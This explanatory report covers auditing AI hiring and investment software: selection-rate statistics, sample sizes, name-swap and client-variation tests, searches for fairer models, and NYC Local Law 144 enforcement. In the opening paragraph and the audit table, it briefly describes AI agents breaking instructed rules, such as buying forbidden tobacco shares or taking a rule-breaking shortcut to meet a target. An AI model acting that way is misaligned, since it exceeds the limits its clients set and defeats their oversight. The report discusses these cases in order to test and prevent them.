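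Li, Fung and colleagues argue that developers should train agents to treat ethical and legal rules as limits on the available strategies, not as penalties to weigh against success. An optimiser can't break an exclusion in its formula, but a language model instructed never to buy tobacco shares can still buy them. A firm that needs a guarantee can use the software that sends orders to the exchange to block orders for any company on a list of tobacco companies. This works if the list is complete, but a similar check works less well for insider trading, because an illegal order for shares looks the same as a legal one.

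## Which audit detects which failure

Each kind of audit examines one part of a system, such as its design, its records, its answers to invented applicants or the portfolio it produced, so it can miss a failure that is obvious in another part. For example, a design review could have shown LinkedIn that predicting who replies to recruiters might favour men. A name-swap test would probably have missed this, because the software based its predictions on people's behaviour rather than their names.

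| Failure | Test that can reveal it | Access needed | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiring** | | | |
| The label copies past decisions | Review of objective and label | Design documents, developers | Size of the effect |
| One group advances less often | Selection rates per job and intersecting group | Applicant records with group data | The cause, and people who never applied |
| The system reacts to a name | Name-swap test | Permission to submit test CVs | Bias in anything both CVs share |
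| The score doesn't predict good work | Validity test | Performance records, or CV pairs of known quality | How rejected applicants would have done |
| A feature reveals sex or race | Proxy tracing | Features, scores and group data | Whether the job justifies the feature |
| An equally accurate model would be fairer | Search for a less discriminatory model | Training data and a way to retrain | Models outside the search |
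| **Investing** | | | |
| The portfolio holds a forbidden company | Holdings audit | All holdings and the client's list | Harms the client didn't list |
| The search for returns favours an industry | Industry weights against a benchmark | Holdings over time | The reason for the difference |
| The adviser ignores or invents a client's values | Client-variation test | Use of the deployed system | What happens later in real accounts |
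| An agent breaks rules to meet a target | Simulated tasks with a tempting shortcut | The agent with its usual tools | Situations nobody simulated |

### Reviewing the design

The cheapest audit takes place before any code runs. The auditor asks what outcome the system predicts, who recorded it, whom the records leave out and what the objective ignores. At pymetrics, an auditor who asked these questions would have learned that the score measured resemblance to employees whom the client had picked. The auditor would still not have known whether this hurt anyone or which group to worry about, since some labels favour a group that managers used to hold to a higher standard. But the auditor can use the answers to decide what to measure next.

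American lenders have run programmes of this kind for decades. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders test their models. Many lenders sort input features into green, yellow and red lists. Green features clearly relate to repaying a loan, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones are forbidden. An employer could put a legally required licence on the green list, gaps in employment on the yellow list and date of birth on the red list. Because reviewers judge each feature separately, they can miss combinations of harmless-looking features that reveal a person's race.

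### Selection rates for intersecting groups

Selection rates show what happened to real applicants. An auditor should calculate them for each job, because pooling hid adverse impact at about a tenth of the pymetrics positions tested for Black applicants. Combinations of race and sex also need their own rates, as this invented example shows:

| Advanced | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
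| White | 50 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 49% |
| Black | 48 of 100 | 34 of 100 | 41% |
| Both races | 49% | 41% | 45% |

The impact ratio is 0.84 for both women and Black applicants, so both groups pass the four-fifths rule. Black women's ratio compared with white men is 0.68, which fails. But dividing applicants into smaller groups makes it harder to distinguish a real gap from chance.

### How many applicants an audit needs

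The power of an audit is its chance of finding a statistically significant gap when a gap of a given size exists. For 80% power, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

applicants, where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two groups' true selection rates. The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the required power.

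| True selection rates | Impact ratio | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | 385 |
| 20% and 16% | 0.8 | 1,440 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.8 | 6,700 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 0.5 | 900 |

The first three rows have the same impact ratio, but the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1, and a smaller gap takes far more data to detect. An employer with 50 male and 50 female applicants would find the gap in the first row significant about one time in six. Small employers can therefore pass an audit simply because they have too little data.

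Without a significance test, the four-fifths rule can flag a fair system by chance. If a fair system advances half of all applicants, and there are 50 in each group, one group's selection rate will be less than 80% of the other's about a quarter of the time. With 100 in each group and a selection rate of 10%, this will happen more than half the time.

An audit needs more applicants when the groups are unequal in size. If only a tenth of applicants belong to the group with the 40% selection rate, the audit in the first row needs about 2,100 people in total instead of 770. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) also covers audits that allow a gap up to a set tolerance. The sample they need depends on how far the true gap exceeds that tolerance. If the true gap is 10 points, an auditor who tolerates a gap of 5 needs roughly four times as many applicants as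 one who tolerates none.

Many lenders don't know their customers' race and estimate it from surnames and addresses. Suppose an employer did this with two equally large groups of applicants and misclassified 20% of each group as belonging to the other. A true gap of 10 percentage points in selection rates would look like 6, and detecting it would take about 1,075 applicants per group instead of 385.

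US guidelines offer small employers a partial solution. When numbers are too small, the four-fifths rule allows evidence from a longer period or from the same procedure "used in the same manner in similar circumstances elsewhere" (quoted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, 2022). An employer with 50 applicants per group each year would need nearly eight years to reach 385, and would probably have changed its software by then. A vendor could reach that number sooner by combining records from many small employers. This is reasonable if they use the same model and cut-off for similar jobs, but combining records from different models would hide failures again.

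Very large employers have the opposite problem, because even minor differences become statistically significant with thousands of applicants, as *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) points out. With 10,000 people per group, selection rates of 50% and 48.5% differ significantly, although the impact ratio is 0.97. An audit report should therefore give the size of the gap and a range of plausible values, but few do. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 sets of results from research on fairness in hiring and found that 21 gave no measure of uncertainty.

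### Name swaps and validity

A name-swap test doesn't depend on how many people apply. If changing the name on a CV changes 6% of a system's decisions, an auditor needs about 750 pairs of CVs to detect a gap of 2.5 percentage points between two groups' rates of advancing. Detecting the same gap among real applicants, half of whom advance, would take about 6,300 people per group. For a small employer, the name-swap test is often the only one with enough statistical power.

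The auditor also has to check that the result doesn't depend on incidental details of the test. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes how Tambe and co-authors did this in a study of teaching job applications. They tested 11 language models and repeated the test with different prompts, with a mostly white school district instead of a diverse one, and without the interview transcripts. The models' slight preference for women and minority candidates remained each time.

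Equal treatment of names doesn't show that a score predicts job performance. The usual check compares employees' scores with their later performance, but employers have performance records only for the people they hired. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and the employer hires the top-scoring 10%. The correlation among those hired will be only about 0.23, because their scores are similar. A useful score can therefore look weak, and the employer needs about 145 hires for an 80% chance of detecting any relationship. Testing the score on pairs of CVs of known quality avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure who would do better work.

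Testing whether a score is equally accurate for two groups takes even more data. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model ranks a random successful case above a random unsuccessful one. In simulations for *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025), a test on 1,000 people, half from each group, had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference in this measure only when the difference was 10 percentage points or more. For differences of 5 points or less, even 2,000 people were far too few. Few employers have performance records for that many people in one job.

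### Tracing a proxy

To test whether a hiring system's data reveal sex, an auditor can train a second model to predict sex from the same features, then measure how often it rates a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man. A result of 50% is no better than chance and means the features reveal nothing, while 90% means they reveal a lot. Wilson and colleagues include this measure in their review and note that it doesn't show how much the information affects hiring decisions. For example, a screening system may receive the name of a women's college and give it no weight.

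The auditor therefore also needs to know which features move the score. Lenders commonly use drop-one analysis, which removes one feature, retrains the model and checks whether the gap between groups shrinks. This can fail when several proxies carry the same information. If a CV mentions both a women's college and a women's chess club, a model retrained without one can use the other, so dropping either alone changes little. Removing related features together works better, but there are many possible groups to test. Several of Black and colleagues' interviewees considered drop-one analysis inadequate for complex models, but it was still the main method at most lenders.

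### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models can be equally accurate and still select different people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group are qualified. Model A wrongly advances 15 men and 5 women, and wrongly rejects 5 men and 15 women. It therefore advances 60 men and 40 women, an impact ratio of 0.67. Model B wrongly advances 10 people of each sex and wrongly rejects 10, so it advances 50 men and 50 women. Both models judge 160 of the 200 applicants correctly.

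*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, developers can almost certainly find a fairer model of equal accuracy unless they already have the fairest one. Under US law, an employer that refuses to adopt such a model can lose a disparate-impact case.

In the simplest search, the developer sets a minimum accuracy and trains many models, each with different random settings or a different sample of the data. The developer measures the gap in selection rates on people whom the models didn't see in training, picks the model with the smallest gap, and measures that model's gap again on a third set of people. The second measurement is needed because the chosen model's gap looked small partly by chance. Suppose the models' true gaps average 10 points and vary by about 2 points, and measurement error is also about 2 points. The best of 100 models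 will seem to have a gap of about 3 points, but its true gap will be about 6.5.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, ran this kind of search on two public data sets. In the first, models predicted who earned over $50,000 a year. Choosing the best of 100 models reduced the gap between groups on new data by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points compared with the average model, depending on the type of model. The predictions also became more useful for one type and less useful for another. The search produced no significant improvement on the second data set, which covered German borrowers, was much smaller and had only a small gap to begin with.

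How long a developer should search depends on the cost of another model and the value of a smaller gap. If each model is an independent draw from the same process, the chance that the next one beats the best of the first *n* is 1/(*n* + 1), or about 1 in 61 after 60 models. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose stopping once

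$$b\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{reduction in the gap from one more model}]\le c$$

where *c* is the cost of training a model and *b* is the value of reducing the gap by one unit. Nobody knows the expected reduction in advance, so they calculate an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. A developer could show this limit to a court as evidence that further searching was unlikely to help.

Hays and colleagues tested models on public data about loans, mortgages and employment. The models' gaps often differed by about 20 points, while their accuracy differed by less than 5. After about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a per cent. Training cost a tiny fraction of a cent per model. But the researchers used samples of only 3,000 people to train the models, and they expect models to vary less with the larger data sets that companies use, so there would be less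 to gain from searching.

The search has other limits. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the fairest model can take an impractical amount of computation, although a developer with full information about the population can feasibly get close. Retraining one type of model also explores only some of the possible models. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes searching across model types as well, using mortgage lending as its example. There is less published work on hiring. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities* tested giving strong minority candidates more weight in the training data, which reduced adverse impact slightly but made the model less accurate.

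An employer that only prompts a language model can't retrain it but could search over prompts. Hays and colleagues suggest that their stopping rule would also work for this search. As with retrained models, the employer would have to test the winning prompt on CVs it had not used in the search.

Companies often resist fairer models. A few people told Black and colleagues that their companies had searched through thousands of models and accepted the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Other lenders accepted no loss of performance. One interviewee thought this inconsistent, because lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as it ages before they retrain it. Many lenders also keep data on race from the people who build the models, because they fear a disparate-treatment claim. At one lender, developers had to change a model without seeing the analysis that showed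 what was wrong with it.

### Matching holdings to a client's list

A holdings audit checks every investment against the client's exclusions. The auditor first identifies the company behind each share or bond, including its parent, since coal miners have passed a screen that checked only a sister company. Next comes looking through funds to the companies inside them. A portfolio's exposure to company *k* is

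$$e_k=w_k+\sum_f w_f\,h_{f,k}$$

where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the portfolio invested in the company directly, *w<sub>f</sub>* the share in fund *f*, and *h<sub>f,k</sub>* the share of that fund invested in the company. Someone with $100,000 might own no tobacco shares directly but keep 70% in a world fund that has 0.9% of its money in tobacco. They would own $630 of tobacco shares.

The list also needs revenue thresholds. A client who excludes companies that get over 5% of their revenue from tobacco will exclude cigarette makers and keep most supermarkets. But a percentage measures how much a company depends on tobacco, not how much it sells. A supermarket chain with $100 billion in revenue, 4% of it from cigarettes, sells four times as much tobacco as a chain of specialist tobacco shops with $1 billion in revenue. Only the client can say whether they object to a company's dependence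 on tobacco or to the amount it sells.

The auditor should sort companies into "allowed", "forbidden" and "not researched", because WisdomTree's model treated missing research as approval. The audit also needs a source that the fund doesn't use, since checking a portfolio against the exclusion list used to build it will reveal listed companies that the fund bought anyway, but not companies that should have been on the list. The audit should cover every trading day, because quarter-end holdings don't show shares that the system bought and sold in between.

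Comparing a portfolio's industry weights with a benchmark's can reveal a preference that breaks no explicit rule. Suppose 10 of 500 available companies make weapons and a model buys 50 companies. If it chose at random, it would hold one weapons maker on average and three or more about 7% of the time, so holding three is weak evidence of a preference. Holding three at every rebalancing for five years would be more convincing, but much of that evidence could be one decision repeated. The auditor can compare the portfolio with others made up of companies similar in size, profitability and risk, to see whether these qualities explain the extra weapons makers.

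### Why an ESG score can't replace the list

If an auditor checked a portfolio's average ESG rating instead, the result would depend on who supplied the ratings. In 2022 the economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared ratings from six agencies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings of the same companies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. If ratings follow normal curves, a correlation of 0.54 means that about a third of the companies in one agency's top half are in the other's bottom half.

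Berg and colleagues traced the disagreement to three sources. Measurement accounted for 56%, because agencies judged the same quality by different evidence. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Scope accounted for 38%, because some agencies covered topics, such as lobbying, that others left out. Only 6% came from giving topics different weights, so a client who chose their own weights would remove little of the disagreement.

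*Market-Implied Sustainability* (Giacometti, Torri and colleagues, 2026) scores European companies by the share of funds with a formal sustainability objective that hold them, minus the share of other funds that do. If 8% of the sustainable funds and 30% of the others own an oil company, its score is −0.22. These scores differed systematically from one provider's ESG ratings. They could help an auditor interpret a vague request such as "something green", but they don't settle what counts as sustainable. Giacometti and colleagues note that fund labels may partly reflect marketing and regulation.

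A client's list avoids this disagreement because it doesn't measure how good a company is overall. If the client forbids tobacco, a cigarette maker's excellent governance is irrelevant. The list also stays the same when the adviser changes ratings provider, but that change could make a portfolio fail a minimum-score rule it had passed, even though neither the companies nor the client had changed.

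### Changing only the client's values

A client-variation test works like a name swap. The auditor keeps the client's age, income, goals and risk tolerance the same, changes only what they say about their values, and checks whether the portfolio changes. For tobacco, three versions of the client are enough to distinguish the main failures. These invented figures show the share of the money that three advisers put into tobacco:

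| What the client says about tobacco | Adviser A | Adviser B | Adviser C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| "I don't want it" | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| "I don't mind it" | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Advisers A and B both follow instructions, but when a client says nothing about tobacco, A takes the silence as permission to buy it and B takes it as an objection. Adviser C ignores the client. The test needs a silent client to distinguish A from B, and a client who doesn't mind tobacco to distinguish B from an adviser that never buys it.

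Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor has to run each version many times and measure how much the portfolio varies for the same client. Showing with 95% confidence that an adviser makes a forbidden purchase in under 1% of runs takes about 300 runs with no such purchase. Some versions should also state the client's objection indirectly, as real clients may.

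Auditors need to repeat all these tests after every change to the model, prompt, data or exclusion list. For example, a food company that passed last year may have bought a tobacco business since. Keeping most test cases the same makes the results comparable, but auditors should add some new ones each time in case developers have tuned the system to the old ones.

### How an audit can mislead

An auditor who chooses the measure after seeing the results can often get the answer they want. Wilson and colleagues reanalysed Wilson and Caliskan's résumé test and compared how often one model selected Black men and white men. The impact ratio was below 0.8 in 55% of cases. With a threshold of 0.67, which they based on statistical significance, only 21% of cases counted as discriminatory. Both thresholds are defensible, but the auditor has to choose one before seeing the results. Opponents of a system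 can cherry-pick too. If they make 20 independent comparisons of a perfectly fair system at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant gap.

Model selection has a similar problem, which Laufer and colleagues call D-hacking. If a company has two models that look identical before launch, it may choose the one that turns out to be less fair. A plaintiff with the later data can then present the other model as the obvious alternative, although the company had no way to know it would be fairer.

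Audits of language models often test a prompt that no employer uses. Researchers may ask the model for a yes or no about one candidate, while an employer describes the company's culture and asks for the best ten. Such additions have brought back bias in some models, so an audit of the simple prompt is weak evidence about the employer's system. The auditor should use the employer's exact prompt, model version and cut-off, and a realistic mix of CVs.

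A fair model can also be part of an unfair process. Suppose software recommends 60% of men and 54% of women, an impact ratio of 0.9. A recruiter then phones 60% of the recommended men but only 50% of the recommended women. Overall, 36% of men and 27% of women get a call, a ratio of 0.75. Recruiters can also make the process fairer than the software by correcting its bias.

Employers also show recruiters the same scores in different ways. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, some pymetrics clients divided recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others saw five tiers. If recruiters phoned only the top tier, an audit of the usual pass mark would have measured a cut-off they didn't use.

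### Access from inside and outside

Outside testing needs little cooperation from the company. An applicant exposed iTutorGroup's alleged age limit by changing a date of birth, and anyone can compare a fund's published holdings with its promises. The auditor tests the product people actually use, and the company can't choose which evidence to show. But an outsider usually can't see the training label, the real applicants or the recruiters' decisions, and can't retrain the model.

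In a US employment case, the plaintiff has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but the company may refuse to share its model and data as trade secrets. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which the plaintiff would get test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data it learned from. The plaintiff would then train as few as seven small models and use a formula to estimate the best combination of accuracy and fairness that a model the size of the company's could achieve. If the company's model falls well short of that, a fairer alternative probably exists. The method has worked on artificial data, but Cen and colleagues haven't yet tested it on a real hiring system.

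Inside access doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the training process limited adverse impact. The later analysis of real applications still found adverse impact at some positions. Both findings can be true, because a model balanced on its training data can produce unequal results when applicants differ from the people in that data.

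Lending provides the best evidence for giving regulators inside access. Financial regulators can examine a lender's models routinely, whereas the EEOC mostly responds to complaints. People at lenders told Black and colleagues that these examinations influenced their work more than the threat of lawsuits did. One said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". The interviews also show how such a system can become a paperwork exercise. Some lenders mainly documented why they had kept a model, and at least one often skipped statistical tests of standard models. The pressure on lenders may now be weaker, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate-impact liability from its main regulation on equal access to credit.

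Employers that buy hiring software can demand audit access in the contract, before they depend on the vendor. The most useful items are a description of the label, the right to submit test CVs to the deployed system, and a log of every score, cut-off and recruiter decision. Employers that can get only one should probably choose the log, because they can submit test CVs as ordinary users but can't reconstruct decisions that nobody recorded.

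## What legally required audits have found

Few employers publish tests of their hiring software unless a law requires it. New York City was the first place in the world to pass such a law, Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has required employers to have certain hiring and promotion tools audited every year and to post a summary of the results. Few employers have posted one, and those summaries show little about how any single employer treats its applicants.

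### What Local Law 144 requires

An independent auditor must calculate selection rates or scoring rates, and the resulting impact ratios, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking it, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The audits also leave out age and disability, so they would not have revealed the age limit that iTutorGroup allegedly used.

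The duties fall on employers, not on the vendors that build most of the software. Whether they apply depends on how much weight an employer gives the tool's output, and in practice each employer judges this for itself. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gives its score more weight would need an audit.

The rules also largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

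### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In late 2023, a team of 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

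The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. Others may have sent the notice by email or put the audit where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law didn't apply to them.

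Auditors said in interviews for a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed impact ratios below 0.8. An employer might risk a city fine rather than give plaintiffs evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more.

Selective publication can make hiring software look much fairer than it is. If half of 100 audits found a ratio below 0.8, and employers published all the favourable audits but only one in ten of the others, the public would see 55 audits, of which 50 (91%) would be favourable. The auditors' impression was that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule.

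### What the published ratios show

The audits that Wright and colleagues collected contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Auditing the Audits*. They collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of the 116 audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because one study counted ratios and the other counted audits. The reports that Wright and colleagues examined had about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8 and they are spread randomly across reports, a report with 30 ratios has about a 50% chance of including at least one. Gerchick and colleagues also used a larger and later sample.

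All the low ratios in the larger sample came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing all men with all women. Groups in these comparisons are often small, so the ratios vary more by chance. Gerchick and colleagues grouped the results by type of comparison and found that in 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of a white group's rate. The rest had no clear pattern.

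Many of the audits also lacked information that a reader would need to interpret them:

| What Gerchick and colleagues found | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable date when the employer first used the tool | 86% |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |

An impact ratio above 1 should be impossible, since the rules compare each group with the most selected one. Such ratios generally appeared because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The Black applicants' ratio is 0.84 if the auditor leaves the small group out of the comparison and 0.70 if the auditor includes it. Leaving out a tiny group can be sensible, but doing so can affect whether the tool appears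 to pass.

Missing data can matter even more. If *a* applicants are known to belong to a group, *s* of them advance, and *x* other applicants didn't state their group, the group's true selection rate must satisfy

$$\frac{s}{a+x}\;\le\;\text{selection rate}\;\le\;\frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90, and another 300 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 300 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 34.6% and the ratio 0.69, but if they were all women who advanced, the ratio would be 1.15.

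By this method, 70% of the published ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues had the necessary figures could really be below 0.8, which they describe as a worst case. When they assumed that the missing applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unidentified applicants advanced. If 144 of the 300 did, at most 156 rejected women could be missing from the count, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.69 to 0.78, assuming the men's rate stayed the same.

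### Why an audit may not describe the employer that posted it

The city's rules let an auditor combine data from many employers that use the same tool. An employer that has never used the tool before can rely on an audit that includes no data on its own applicants. Pooling can also hide adverse impact at a particular employer or in a particular job, as with the pymetrics data.

Gerchick and colleagues found many identical figures in reports from different companies. They think reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about HireVue's tools probably include results from the same analyses. That may be legal, but a candidate who reads JetBlue's report can't tell how much of it concerns people who applied to JetBlue.

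An audit of the right applicants may still test the wrong cut-off, because the city's scoring rate uses the median score even when the employer uses a different cut-off.

About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, which the rules allow if there aren't enough real data. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on sex, so the audit would almost certainly have produced a good result, however the tool treated real men and women.

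### Two complaints in two years

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Hoodline (2026) reports that the department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of those calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes one case in which the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. Even a perfect hotline might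 not have received many complaints, because applicants rarely know that software has scored them or whether the law covers that software.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Both reviews covered only companies that had posted something, so neither could show how many others should have posted an audit and didn't.

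The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and check audits more carefully. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had said the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department has that power and rarely uses it.

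Mayor Zohran Mamdani's office has since pledged the department 180 more staff over three years, according to Documented's *Mamdani’s Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency* (2026). The new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has made algorithmic decisions one of several priorities. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated employment tools, pricing systems and chatbots now. The New York City Council has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. It is not yet clear whether more employers will post audits as a result.

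### What other laws require of hiring and lending software

Most other American rules encourage testing without requiring it. Under California regulations in force since October 2025, an employer's testing for bias, or the lack of it, can count as evidence in a discrimination case. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

Since October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from defending against a discrimination claim by saying that software made the decision, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The state's human rights commission may consider bias testing but doesn't have to. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions.

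Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required employers to assess high-risk systems every year, but replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. Mills says the new law requires "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination, but that was the old law's standard, so the description may be out of date.

The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or assesses borrowers' creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers must examine their training data for likely biases, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Lenders must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. But for hiring and credit, developers check their own compliance, and nobody has to publish impact ratios. These duties were due to start in August 2026, and the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

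American lenders have to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, even if software made it. Mortgage lenders must also report each application's outcome along with the applicant's race and sex, and the government publishes a version of these records. The published records may be more useful than a bias audit, because outsiders can choose their own comparisons and the lender can't withhold an unflattering result. No American law requires anything comparable from employers.

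In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Employers now have less reason to fear that a ratio published under Local Law 144 will bring a federal investigation, although applicants can still sue. Employers might therefore publish more ratios, but the fear of an investigation was also supposed to help make them fix bad ones.

### Does any rule test an adviser against the client's values?

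No major rule requires the client-variation test described earlier, in which only the client's stated values change. The EU comes closest. Its suitability rules require advisers to ask about sustainability preferences and forbid them to present a product as meeting those preferences if it doesn't. If no available product meets the preferences, the client can change them, and the adviser must record this. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, also expects firms to regularly test the algorithms behind automated advice. Since sustainability preferences are part of the suitability check, those tests should presumably cover them.

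The rules define these preferences partly by regulatory categories, such as the minimum share of a portfolio held in "sustainable" investments. A client who doesn't want to own tobacco companies may find no obvious place on the form to say so.

ESMA's guidelines on fund names are more concrete. A fund with a word such as "sustainable" or "ESG" in its name should invest at least 80% of its money in line with its stated environmental or social aims. It should also exclude tobacco producers and makers of certain banned weapons. If its name suggests environmental benefits, it should also exclude companies that earn more than set shares of their revenue from fossil fuels. These limits have applied to existing funds since May 2025. An auditor can check a fund's holdings against the limits, but they don't cover whether an adviser recommends the right fund to a particular client.

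The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule in 2023 on the use of predictive analytics by brokers and investment advisers, then withdrew it in June 2025. The rule would have required firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in which their technology put the firm ahead of the client, for instance by steering clients towards funds with higher fees. An adviser could have bought tobacco shares for a client who objected to them and still complied, as long as the firm gained nothing at the client's expense.

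### False assurance or a first step?

Critics of mandatory audits argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it lets a company present an untested or biased system as fair. Gerchick and colleagues found some support for this. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version left out the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. When the law took effect, some news reports also said that companies would have to prove their software wasn't racist or sexist, which the law has never required.

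These examples show that companies make misleading claims, but not that anyone believes them. Job applicants may rarely see the audits. In Wright and colleagues' study, even students trained to look for audits often failed to find one in half an hour.

Defenders reply that disclosure is a first step. Wright and colleagues, who also criticise the law, think it is most likely to help by making employers pause, measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also reports that some employers gave up the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. But this doesn't necessarily make hiring fairer, because an employer that drops its software goes back to relying on recruiters, whose decisions the law doesn't require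 anyone to audit.

Outsiders could find the flaws in these audits only because the law made employers publish them, which is a stronger point in its favour. The random scores, the duplicated results and the Comptroller's 17 potential violations all came from public documents. The audits give false assurance mainly because of what the law lets employers leave out, and better rules could fix much of that. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and want auditors to report results at the cut-offs employers actually use. Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result.

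Wright and colleagues also suggest a legal minimum for the impact ratio, which is riskier. When few people apply, a fair tool's ratio can easily fall below 0.8 by chance. A minimum would therefore also need a test of statistical significance, or it would penalise many small employers for chance results.
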